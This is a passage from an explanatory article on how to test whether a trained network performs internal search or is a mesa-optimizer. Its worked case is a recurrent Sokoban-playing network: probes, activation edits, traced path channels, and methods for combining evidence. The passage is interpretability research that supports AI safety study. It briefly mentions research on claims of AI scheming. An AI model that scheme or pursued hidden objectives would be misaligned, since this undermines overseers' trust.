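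To measure how much an algorithm matters, the tester can disable it on a representative sample of inputs and count how many decisions change. Many should change if the algorithm normally determines the output. A sample of hard puzzles would not be enough, because look-ahead is most useful there. The tester can also collect inputs on which the algorithm and the strongest known heuristic would produce different actions, and record which action the model takes.

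The two sets of Leela puzzles give only a rough idea of how often look-ahead or caution prevails when they disagree. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the total, but the two mechanisms may have agreed on many of the solved ones, and the sets leave out puzzles that no layer solved. A fair count would require choosing positions where the mechanisms disagree before checking which move the full network plays.

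## A worked case: the tests run on one Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have applied most of these tests to one small recurrent network that plays Sokoban. They varied its thinking time, read and edited its plans, changed the levels and traced much of its computation. The team that studied the network most closely has twice changed its verdict on whether the network is an internal optimizer.

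### The game and the network

The levels are 10-by-10 grids with an outer wall, four boxes and four targets. In most of the experiments, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and loses 1 for each box it pushes off. It also loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions score higher.

Guez and colleagues designed the network, DRC(3,3). It has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board, so the network can store information about a square in the matching place. Before each move, the network runs for three ticks, where a tick is one pass through all three layers. It carries its activations over to the next move. Each layer computes a square's activations mainly from the 3-by-3 block around it, so information about a distant wall or target usually takes several ticks to reach a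 box's square.

Training was model-free, and the original network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy with 1.29 million weights for 2 billion steps. It solved 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. Bush and colleagues trained another copy for 250 million steps. The copies share a design but have different weights, so a detail of one may not hold for another.

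### Extra thinking steps

Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. The agent's success on medium levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain in their copy. Six thinking steps raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels. But with the extra steps, the network also failed about 2% of levels that it had solved without them. Beyond 16 steps, its success rate fell slightly.

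The extra time mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the level unsolvable. This haste may not be a simple mistake, because each step reduces the reward, and an agent can sometimes get more reward on average by playing fast and failing a few levels.

Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor had length 2 and three when it had length 14. The decoded plans showed a route extending backward from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance,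 the agent's planned first push changed.

Local rules that pass information along the corridor would produce the same pattern as a backward search, because a longer corridor adds distance but no routes to compare.

The number of thinking steps the network needed on a level did not match how much work A* had to do, although Taufeeque and colleagues mention a weak correlation in a figure caption. This is only weak evidence against search, because A* examines whole-board positions one at a time, while the network can extend routes for several boxes in a single tick. There is little reason to expect the same levels to be hard for both.

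### Walking in circles

The network sometimes takes extra steps that give it more time to compute. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that on harder levels the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box. Each circle lowers the agent's reward, so training should have discouraged circling unless it was useful.

Several experiments suggest that the agent's circling is useful. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the circles that otherwise began in the first five steps. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually made the same moves it would have made after the circle. Its decoded plans were worse when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments in other levels. They then improved about 60% faster per step than plans did outside circles.

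The researchers also trained new copies that could wait in place for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these networks waited instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent waiting and circling stayed roughly the same.

This is strong evidence that the network does useful computation while pacing in circles, but not that the computation is search. A rule such as "keep walking until a strong route leads away from a box" could produce the same behaviour. The network also shows little sign of representing its own pacing. A probe trained to detect it had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always guessing "pacing".

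### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan by using two probes to make predictions about each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn together as arrows on a map, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

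Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes and then edited the activations to change the probes' outputs. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
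| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best-case test, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. They added this test because the network seemed to resist edits that would trap a box. The resistance might come from evaluating the consequences of a push, or from a rule against pushing boxes into corners.

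The box-direction probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance, and the edits show that the network uses much of what this probe reads. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but edits based on it rarely worked.

Bush and colleagues' edits also worked better in later layers than in the first. In the third layer, the edits made the agent push a box along the longer of two routes in 80.6% of specially designed levels, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

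Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. The researchers edited the activations to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor entrance, as if the backward route had already reached it. With suitable edits, the agent could solve such levels without thinking steps. This is good evidence that the thinking steps help by completing a plan, but it does not show that the network chose that plan from several.

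### Blocked routes and larger boards

Bush and colleagues ran a version of the detour test by adding a wall across a planned route after the first step. In all five examples they describe, the network formed a new route around the wall. When they removed walls to open shortcuts, the network switched to the shortcut in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

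The two missed shortcuts are not strong evidence against search. A system that kept comparing routes by length would have taken every shortcut, but many search programs stop once they find an adequate plan. The five successful detours are not strong evidence for search either, because rules that stop a route at a wall and extend it wherever there is space would also find a way round.

The network even drew routes between boxes and targets in levels that contained no agent to push the boxes, though in some of these levels the routes later disappeared. Route-drawing evidently does not always depend on whether anything could carry out the plan.

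Networks of this design can also solve some problems larger than those they were trained on. Guez and colleagues trained their network on levels with four boxes, and its success fell by only 3.5% when they raised the number to seven. The network's final stage accepts only 10-by-10 grids, so to test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a small probe that reads the next move from the third layer. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels more than 10 squares long in both directions, and 221 of 486 levels no larger than its training levels.

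The network failed on some simple large levels. In one series, the agent had to push boxes through a zigzag of parallel lanes. The network solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger board, however much thinking time it had. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found a reason for such failures in the activations that carry the plan, which fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain these activations by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The network had a more general procedure with too weak a signal, though someone who saw only the original failures might have concluded that it had memorized short routes.

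### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* inspected all 96 channels to find that procedure. It identified 59 path channels, which store future moves. If the "push right" channel is active on a square, for example, the agent will probably push a box right from there. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-term information, such as the next action or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

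The researchers tested this division by erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and letting them recompute their activations from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% for the other channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term information the network needs.

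The researchers then examined the kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how activations on nearby squares affect each other. The kernels build a route in four main ways:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these routes by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
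3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route. The same extension kernels can carry a negative activation back along the route and erase it.
4. When several directions are active on one square, their channels suppress each other until the strongest one remains. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this by storing pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead in separate long-term channels, which are not part of the winner-takes-all competition. After the agent makes the first push, the network moves the second push into the short-term channels.

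The backward erasing is clearest on a 20-by-20 level where a route growing from the target reaches a junction. The route could turn there, but it continues upwards because the kernels for straight routes are stronger, and it ends at a wall. A negative activation then spreads back towards the junction and weakens the upward route, and the branch that turns grows until it connects with the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

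The Sokoban network removes a failed route starting from its closed end, as does the maze network in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project that led to the Sokoban research. Only the Sokoban network has a known way to choose between two open routes.

Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Most also showed the expected pattern of suppression between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although networks with other designs may solve Sokoban differently.

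### Two equally good routes

The researchers demonstrated the choice between routes on a level where the agent can push a box to its target either down and then right or right and then down. Both routes are the same length.

By the second tick, the path channels show the beginnings of both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes from the box and from the target and add the turns. Meanwhile, the two channels suppress each other on the box's square. "Down" starts slightly stronger, and by the sixth tick it has suppressed "right". For instance, if the gap between two activations doubled each tick, a lead of 0.02 would grow to 0.64 in five ticks.

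When the researchers deleted the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network had two candidate routes and that these connections select between them. Neither the probes nor the thinking-time tests had established this.

The two routes were equally good, and the network chose "down" over "right" because the weights by which a channel reinforces itself are stronger for "down". A search program also needs some way to break ties, so a level where one route is better would be more informative.

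The researchers built such a level, with a route of length 13 on the left and one of length 7 on the right. They started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and won. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the shorter route won.

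The network therefore favours the route that connects first or most strongly. It usually picks short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete. But nothing in the competition between routes seems to measure length, even though six extra pushes would lower the agent's score by at least 0.6 points.

### The changing verdict

Guez and colleagues concluded from their network's behaviour that it had learned an algorithm for approximate planning. In July 2024, *Pacing Outside the Box* went further and introduced FAR AI's copy as a replica of "the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found". The evidence was still behavioural. One reader asked whether the network might be using the extra time to extract more complex features from the picture instead of searching. In the same discussion, a member of the team called the network a good candidate for a mesa-optimizer but said it remained to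 be seen how good.

The team's full paper was more cautious. In a version revised in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they had found neither several plans represented at once nor values for choosing between them. Bush and colleagues studied similar evidence from their own copy of the network and were more positive. They saw routes growing from both ends and the network abandoning routes that would not work, so they described its method as resembling a parallel search in both directions.

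*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, returned to the term "mesa-optimizer" and claimed to have located the planning process and a learned value function. In the slides for the presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues were a little more guarded about the value function, calling it "sort of a value function".

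The tracing filled one of the two gaps in the evidence that led to the earlier negative verdict, because it revealed competing routes and the connections that select between them. It only partly filled the other, because the quantity that determines which route wins is a poor measure of a plan's value.

### Checking the mechanism against the definition

The network meets some parts of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search more clearly than others.

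| Part of the definition | What the network does | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates several plans | Extends two routes for the same box at the same time | Yes, at least for partial plans |
| Predicts outcomes | Extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, and negative activations mark impossible moves | Partly; the known predictions are local |
| Evaluates the outcomes | Routes gain activation from targets and lose it at obstacles | Partly; activation ignores length and depends on direction |
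| Selects the plan with the highest value | The strongest direction suppresses the others | Yes, if activation counts as value |

The disagreement is mainly about the third row. The case for calling activation a value is that it rises when a route leads to a target, falls when the route is blocked, and determines which route the agent takes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares activation to an estimate of how good an action is in a given situation. The paper acknowledges that activation does not match the training reward, and suggests that the network's objective differs harmlessly from the training objective, as a mesa-optimizer's may.

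But this reply makes the claim harder to test. If the supposed objective is "whatever gives a route a strong activation", the network will always appear to maximize it. Even an object that optimizes nothing, such as a bottle cap, would pass a test like that. The claim has more content if the objective is "connect each box to a free target by a possible route", because the network could fail to pursue that.

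The network sometimes fails. In one level, it keeps pushing two boxes in turn onto the same target, removing one to make room for the other. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. These errors suggest that the network uses a set of local rules that usually produces workable plans, although an imperfect search could make the same errors.

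Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network does better. In some levels, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. In others, it abandons a short route because the box would block a corridor the agent needs. Here the network seems to evaluate consequences beyond a single route. However, the examples come from a few handmade levels, and the tracing does not show how the network detects such conflicts.

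On current evidence, the network is best described as doing a partial search for workable routes, built from simple local rules. It compares candidate routes, which a pure bundle of heuristics does not do. Whether it is an internal optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on whether the activation of a route counts as an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is suggestive but incomplete.

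### Tests that nobody has reported

None of these studies changed the value of a goal. All targets in Sokoban are worth the same, so the existing copies have had no chance to learn that one could become less valuable than another. The test with a display of exit values would work here too if the tester trained a new copy on levels that have more targets than boxes and display each target's value. The tester could then change the displayed values during a level and see whether the network redirects a box.

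A simpler experiment is possible with the existing weights. The network has channels that mark the targets, and a tester could weaken the mark for one target while leaving the input picture unchanged. If routes get their value from the targets they reach, every route to that target should weaken and boxes should go elsewhere. This result would still not show whether the mark gives routes value or merely starts them, because the same activations in the path channels store a route and determine whether it wins. To distinguish the two, the tester would have to find a way to change the strength of a whole route without changing where it leads.

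The effect of thinking time also needs a better test. The corridor experiment varied distance, but nobody has reported separately varying the number of workable routes. Some levels have one route that is quick to find and a better one that takes longer. On these levels, the traced mechanism implies that the first route to connect should usually suppress the other, so extra time should seldom make the network switch. A system that kept searching for the highest reward would switch more often.

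It is also unclear how often the choice between routes matters in ordinary play. The researchers deleted the winner-takes-all connections on a level they had built with two equal routes. A tester could delete the same connections on thousands of ordinary levels and count how many pushes change. They should also check how many of those pushes involved two workable routes, since the connections may also help suppress routes that lead nowhere.

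None of the studies reports running the same probes, edits and wall changes on a program known to search. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether such a program would have taken all five of Bush and colleagues' shortcuts, or how often edits to its stored plan would have changed its moves. None reports a goal-directedness score such as MEG for the network either, but this matters less because the score could not distinguish the network from a lookup table with the same policy.

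## Weighing the results together, and the limits of any test

One good set of local rules could produce the Sokoban network's results on thinking time, decodable plans, edits and blocked routes, so these are not four separate pieces of evidence for internal search.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose an agent passes three tests, and the tester has measured how often comparison systems pass each one.

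| Test | Optimizers that pass | Heuristic systems that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| New layouts | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Extra thinking time | 90% | 45% | 2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 12, which raises the probability of an optimizer from 50% to 92%. But this is correct only if the results are independent among systems of the same kind, so that a heuristic system that passes the detour test is no more likely than any other heuristic system to pass the rest. In practice, a heuristic system with many well-tuned rules will tend to pass all three tests, and a badly trained one will tend to fail them all. In the extreme case, every system that passes the detour test also passes the other two, so those two passes add no evidence. The combined ratio is then only 3, which gives a probability of 75%.

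The correct calculation takes account of earlier results. If *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and *T*<sub>3</sub> are the three passes, *O* is an optimizer and *H* is a heuristic system, then

$$\frac{P(T_1,T_2,T_3 \mid O)}{P(T_1,T_2,T_3 \mid H)} = \frac{P(T_1 \mid O)}{P(T_1 \mid H)} \times \frac{P(T_2 \mid O,T_1)}{P(T_2 \mid H,T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_3 \mid O,T_1,T_2)}{P(T_3 \mid H,T_1,T_2)}$$

Suppose 75% of the heuristic systems that pass the detour test also pass the layout test, and 90% of those that pass both also pass the thinking-time test. If optimizers still pass each test 90% of the time, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1 = 3.6, which gives a probability of 78%.

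To estimate the overlap, the tester can run all three tests on the same comparison systems. Out of 20 heuristic systems, about one would be expected to pass all three tests if the tests are independent, and six if they overlap completely. The heuristic systems should also be about as good at the ordinary task as the agent. Otherwise the ratios will partly measure general competence.

Tests provide stronger evidence together when they rule out different alternatives to internal optimization. An agent with a successor representation can pass any number of devaluation tests but will probably fail a detour test, so one detour test adds more evidence than another devaluation test would.

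Strong evidence for one part of a definition also cannot make up for weak evidence for another. An internal optimizer needs a set of candidates, a represented objective and a selection step. If a tester is 95% sure of the candidates and 90% sure of the selection step but only 40% sure of the objective, the tester can be at most 40% sure that the system is an optimizer.

### When results conflict

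In Ma and Rui's tests of Llama-3.1-70B, for example, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect. Suppose a probe succeeds in 90% of networks that use such information and 60% of networks that do not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that patching has no effect in 20% of networks that use the information and 90% of those that do not, a ratio of 0.22. If the probability that the network uses the information was 50% beforehand, the two results together lower it to 25%. The patching result counts for more because its ratio is further from 1.

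An edit can also fail because it is too weak or because the network uses the information only on other inputs, so the tester should make the same kind of edit somewhere it ought to work. Patching Llama at the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme, so the technique worked. The failed edit at the line break therefore makes it unlikely that Llama used a rhyme stored there in these poems, but it is little evidence about whether the model plans in other tasks.

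### The lookup-table argument

Behavioural tests have a limit that combining them cannot remove. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an enormous but finite list of every sensible conversation people could type in an hour. The machine finds the conversations that begin with whatever the two parties have typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It can discuss any subject, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking.

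The same argument applies to search. A table copied from a planner gets the same MEG score as the planner. If the table covers every situation that might arise, no other behavioural test of limited length could distinguish the two either.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the fault in Block's lookup-table machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That matters for defining intelligence, but Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so the lookup table would not be an optimizer however well it behaved.

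A more practical objection is that the table would be too big. Block considered an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument about the concept of intelligence required only that the machine be logically possible. But someone testing a real network can rule out any table too big to fit inside it.

A table over *n* yes-or-no inputs needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, which is about a thousand for 10 inputs and a billion for 30. A Sokoban board has 64 squares inside its outer wall. Even if each square could only be wall or floor, there would be 2<sup>64</sup> arrangements (about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>), although many would not be playable. FAR AI's Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, which take up only about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. Ginsberg raised the same problem in *Universal Planning* for planning systems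 that store an action for every situation, because the table must generally grow exponentially with the complexity of the task.

A tester can try only some of the possible inputs, so *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the smallest table that could reproduce a given set of results. If the table has *M* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry *i* appears *n<sub>i</sub>* times, the table needs at least this many bits:

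$$L = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{M}{n_i}$$

For *N* different Sokoban positions and four equally common moves, this comes to *N*(log<sub>2</sub> 2*N* + 3) bits, which exceeds 41 million at about 1.7 million positions. A network of 41 million bits that gave the right move in more positions than that could not be storing each position with its move. But a table that used a formula to turn positions into entry numbers would not have to store the positions, and might hold about 20 million moves at two bits each. A careful tester would therefore use more than 20 million positions.

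This size argument rules out a plain table, but not a set of rules that combine. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries, while column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Block suggested a smaller machine that combined some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", like those of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. The realistic alternative to an internal optimizer is therefore a compact set of rules.

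### Freedom in matching an algorithm to a network

Looking inside the network can distinguish a table from a planner, but the tester needs a way to decide which algorithm the network runs. A tester with enough freedom in labeling internal states could match almost anything to any algorithm. For example, the tester could label three successive temperatures of a cooling stone "list the routes", "compare them" and "choose the shortest". The labels would fit what happened, but would not predict what the stone would do if the routes were different.

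Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a stricter standard. A network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. For every allowed change *i*,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and *ω* translates the changes.

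Suppose routes A and B have lengths 5 and 8 in one maze, and 12 and 15 in another. A network that compares lengths picks A in both. The tester copies the activations that supposedly hold A's length from the network's run on the second maze into its run on the first. If the network compares lengths, it should now compare 12 with 8 and pick B. If those activations only meant "take A", it should still pick A. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's choice matches the length-comparing algorithm's.

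High accuracy does not show that a network runs an algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, such translations can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. In their experiments, the translation matched an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" to language models with random weights, and the match was 100% accurate. The models could not do the task, so the translation must have supplied the missing computation. It failed to generalize to sentences with names absent from its training. As with probes, a tester should therefore prefer simple translations and try the same method on an untrained network. The tester should also try the translations on new kinds of input.

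Simple translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model writes. Suppose it holds −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a second unit, which determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", holds −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The state is then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman".

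If the tester swaps information along the diagonal between the two units, copying from "the woman" to "the man" raises both numbers by 1 and gives (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", so it looks as if it uses gender to choose the verb, although it never does. *Parasite Features* also reports such false features in real models, in grammar and two-digit addition tasks. Someone looking for a plan could make the same mistake by combining an unused trace of the future route with a direction that controls the next move. Changing the two parts separately, where possible, would help expose the error.

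Several explanations may also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that could each do the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network, including matches for each algorithm. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once tended to have fewer.

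Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it helps to predict or control the network. For a test of search, the remaining explanations need to agree on whether the network has a comparison step. They can place that step in different units without changing the verdict, but if some of them work without it, the tester needs another experiment.

How quickly a network learns related tasks could provide further evidence. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small networks to calculate 2*x* + 2. A network could double *x* and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. Both methods give the same outputs, and probes could read the intermediate results of both. But a network that doubles first should learn 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, because it has to change only one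 step. By this measure, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 were unclear.

A tester could change a maze agent's penalty for muddy squares, retrain copies of the agent, and measure how quickly they adapt. An agent that scores routes might need to change only that one penalty, while a bundle of heuristics might need to change many rules. However, Morrison and colleagues describe a handcrafted network for which learning speed and internal inspection point to different algorithms, so learning speed alone is not conclusive.

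### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the difficulty is more basic than the choice of method. They argue that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They doubt that goals leave a common internal trace, since two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might look for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They also cite research on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing that particular goal.

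But a measurement can depend on a framework and still be objective within it. A car's speed depends on whether you measure it relative to the road or to another car, but everyone who measures it relative to the road should get the same answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar reply about goal-directedness, since a formal measure is explicit about which objectives it considers. The other arguments are also limited. If many mechanisms can produce the same goal, a universal goal detector may be impossible, but researchers can still study one network at a time. A tester could also offer the mouse a yellow block to test whether it wants cheese or yellow things.

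Even so, researchers could agree on every weight in the Sokoban network and still disagree about whether a route's activation counts as its value. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that "How goal-directed is this system?" has no single answer until someone chooses a definition. Their argument is much weaker for narrower questions, such as whether two routes stay active when researchers delete certain connections.

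They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations. Such simulations could help predict harmful behaviour but have the same limit as other behavioural tests.

### How much search, where, and with what control

Another response is to allow answers between yes and no. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction treats an algorithm as either a match or not, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. An overall accuracy score only partly solves this, because a network that matches a route-comparing algorithm 80% of the time may compare routes perfectly in most mazes and never in the rest, or imprecisely in all of them.

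A tester can instead estimate how many candidates the network compares, how far ahead it predicts their results, which inputs it does this for, and how often the comparison determines the output. Suppose a maze agent has at least two candidate routes active in 300 of 1,000 ordinary decisions. If disabling the comparison changes 60 of those 300 choices and none of the others, the comparison affects 6% of all decisions and 20% of those with competing routes. The tester has to measure the effect on the output separately because a network may find a good action and then override it, as the chess network Leela sometimes does.

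Search can be important even if the percentage is low. If the agent compares options only in rare, high-stakes situations, the 6% may include most of the decisions that could cause serious harm. The tester should report those situations separately.

### Reporting a verdict

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that claims of AI scheming are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of the mechanism. The same is true of claims about search. The template below has example entries for an imaginary maze agent.

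| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System and definition | One trained agent with fixed weights; "search" means generating routes, scoring them and selecting the best |
| Strongest heuristic rival | Fills in dead ends, then takes the corridor that points most directly at the exit |
| Inputs | 1,000 decisions in ordinary mazes, and 200 new mazes in which the rival takes the longer route |
| Comparison systems | In the new mazes, a value-iteration agent takes the shorter route 98% of the time; the rival never does |
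| Results, including failures | The agent takes the shorter route 81% of the time; swapping route lengths has the predicted effect in 70% of trials, against 6% for random swaps; extra thinking time does not help |
| Combined likelihood ratio | Between 3 and 8, depending on how much the results overlap |
| Amount, scope and control | Compares two routes, only at junctions near the exit; disabling the comparison changes 6% of ordinary decisions |
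| Verdict | Probably a partial search: 75% to 89%, from a starting probability of 50% |
| What would change the verdict | A rule-based system that produces the same results, or a failure to choose correctly among three routes |
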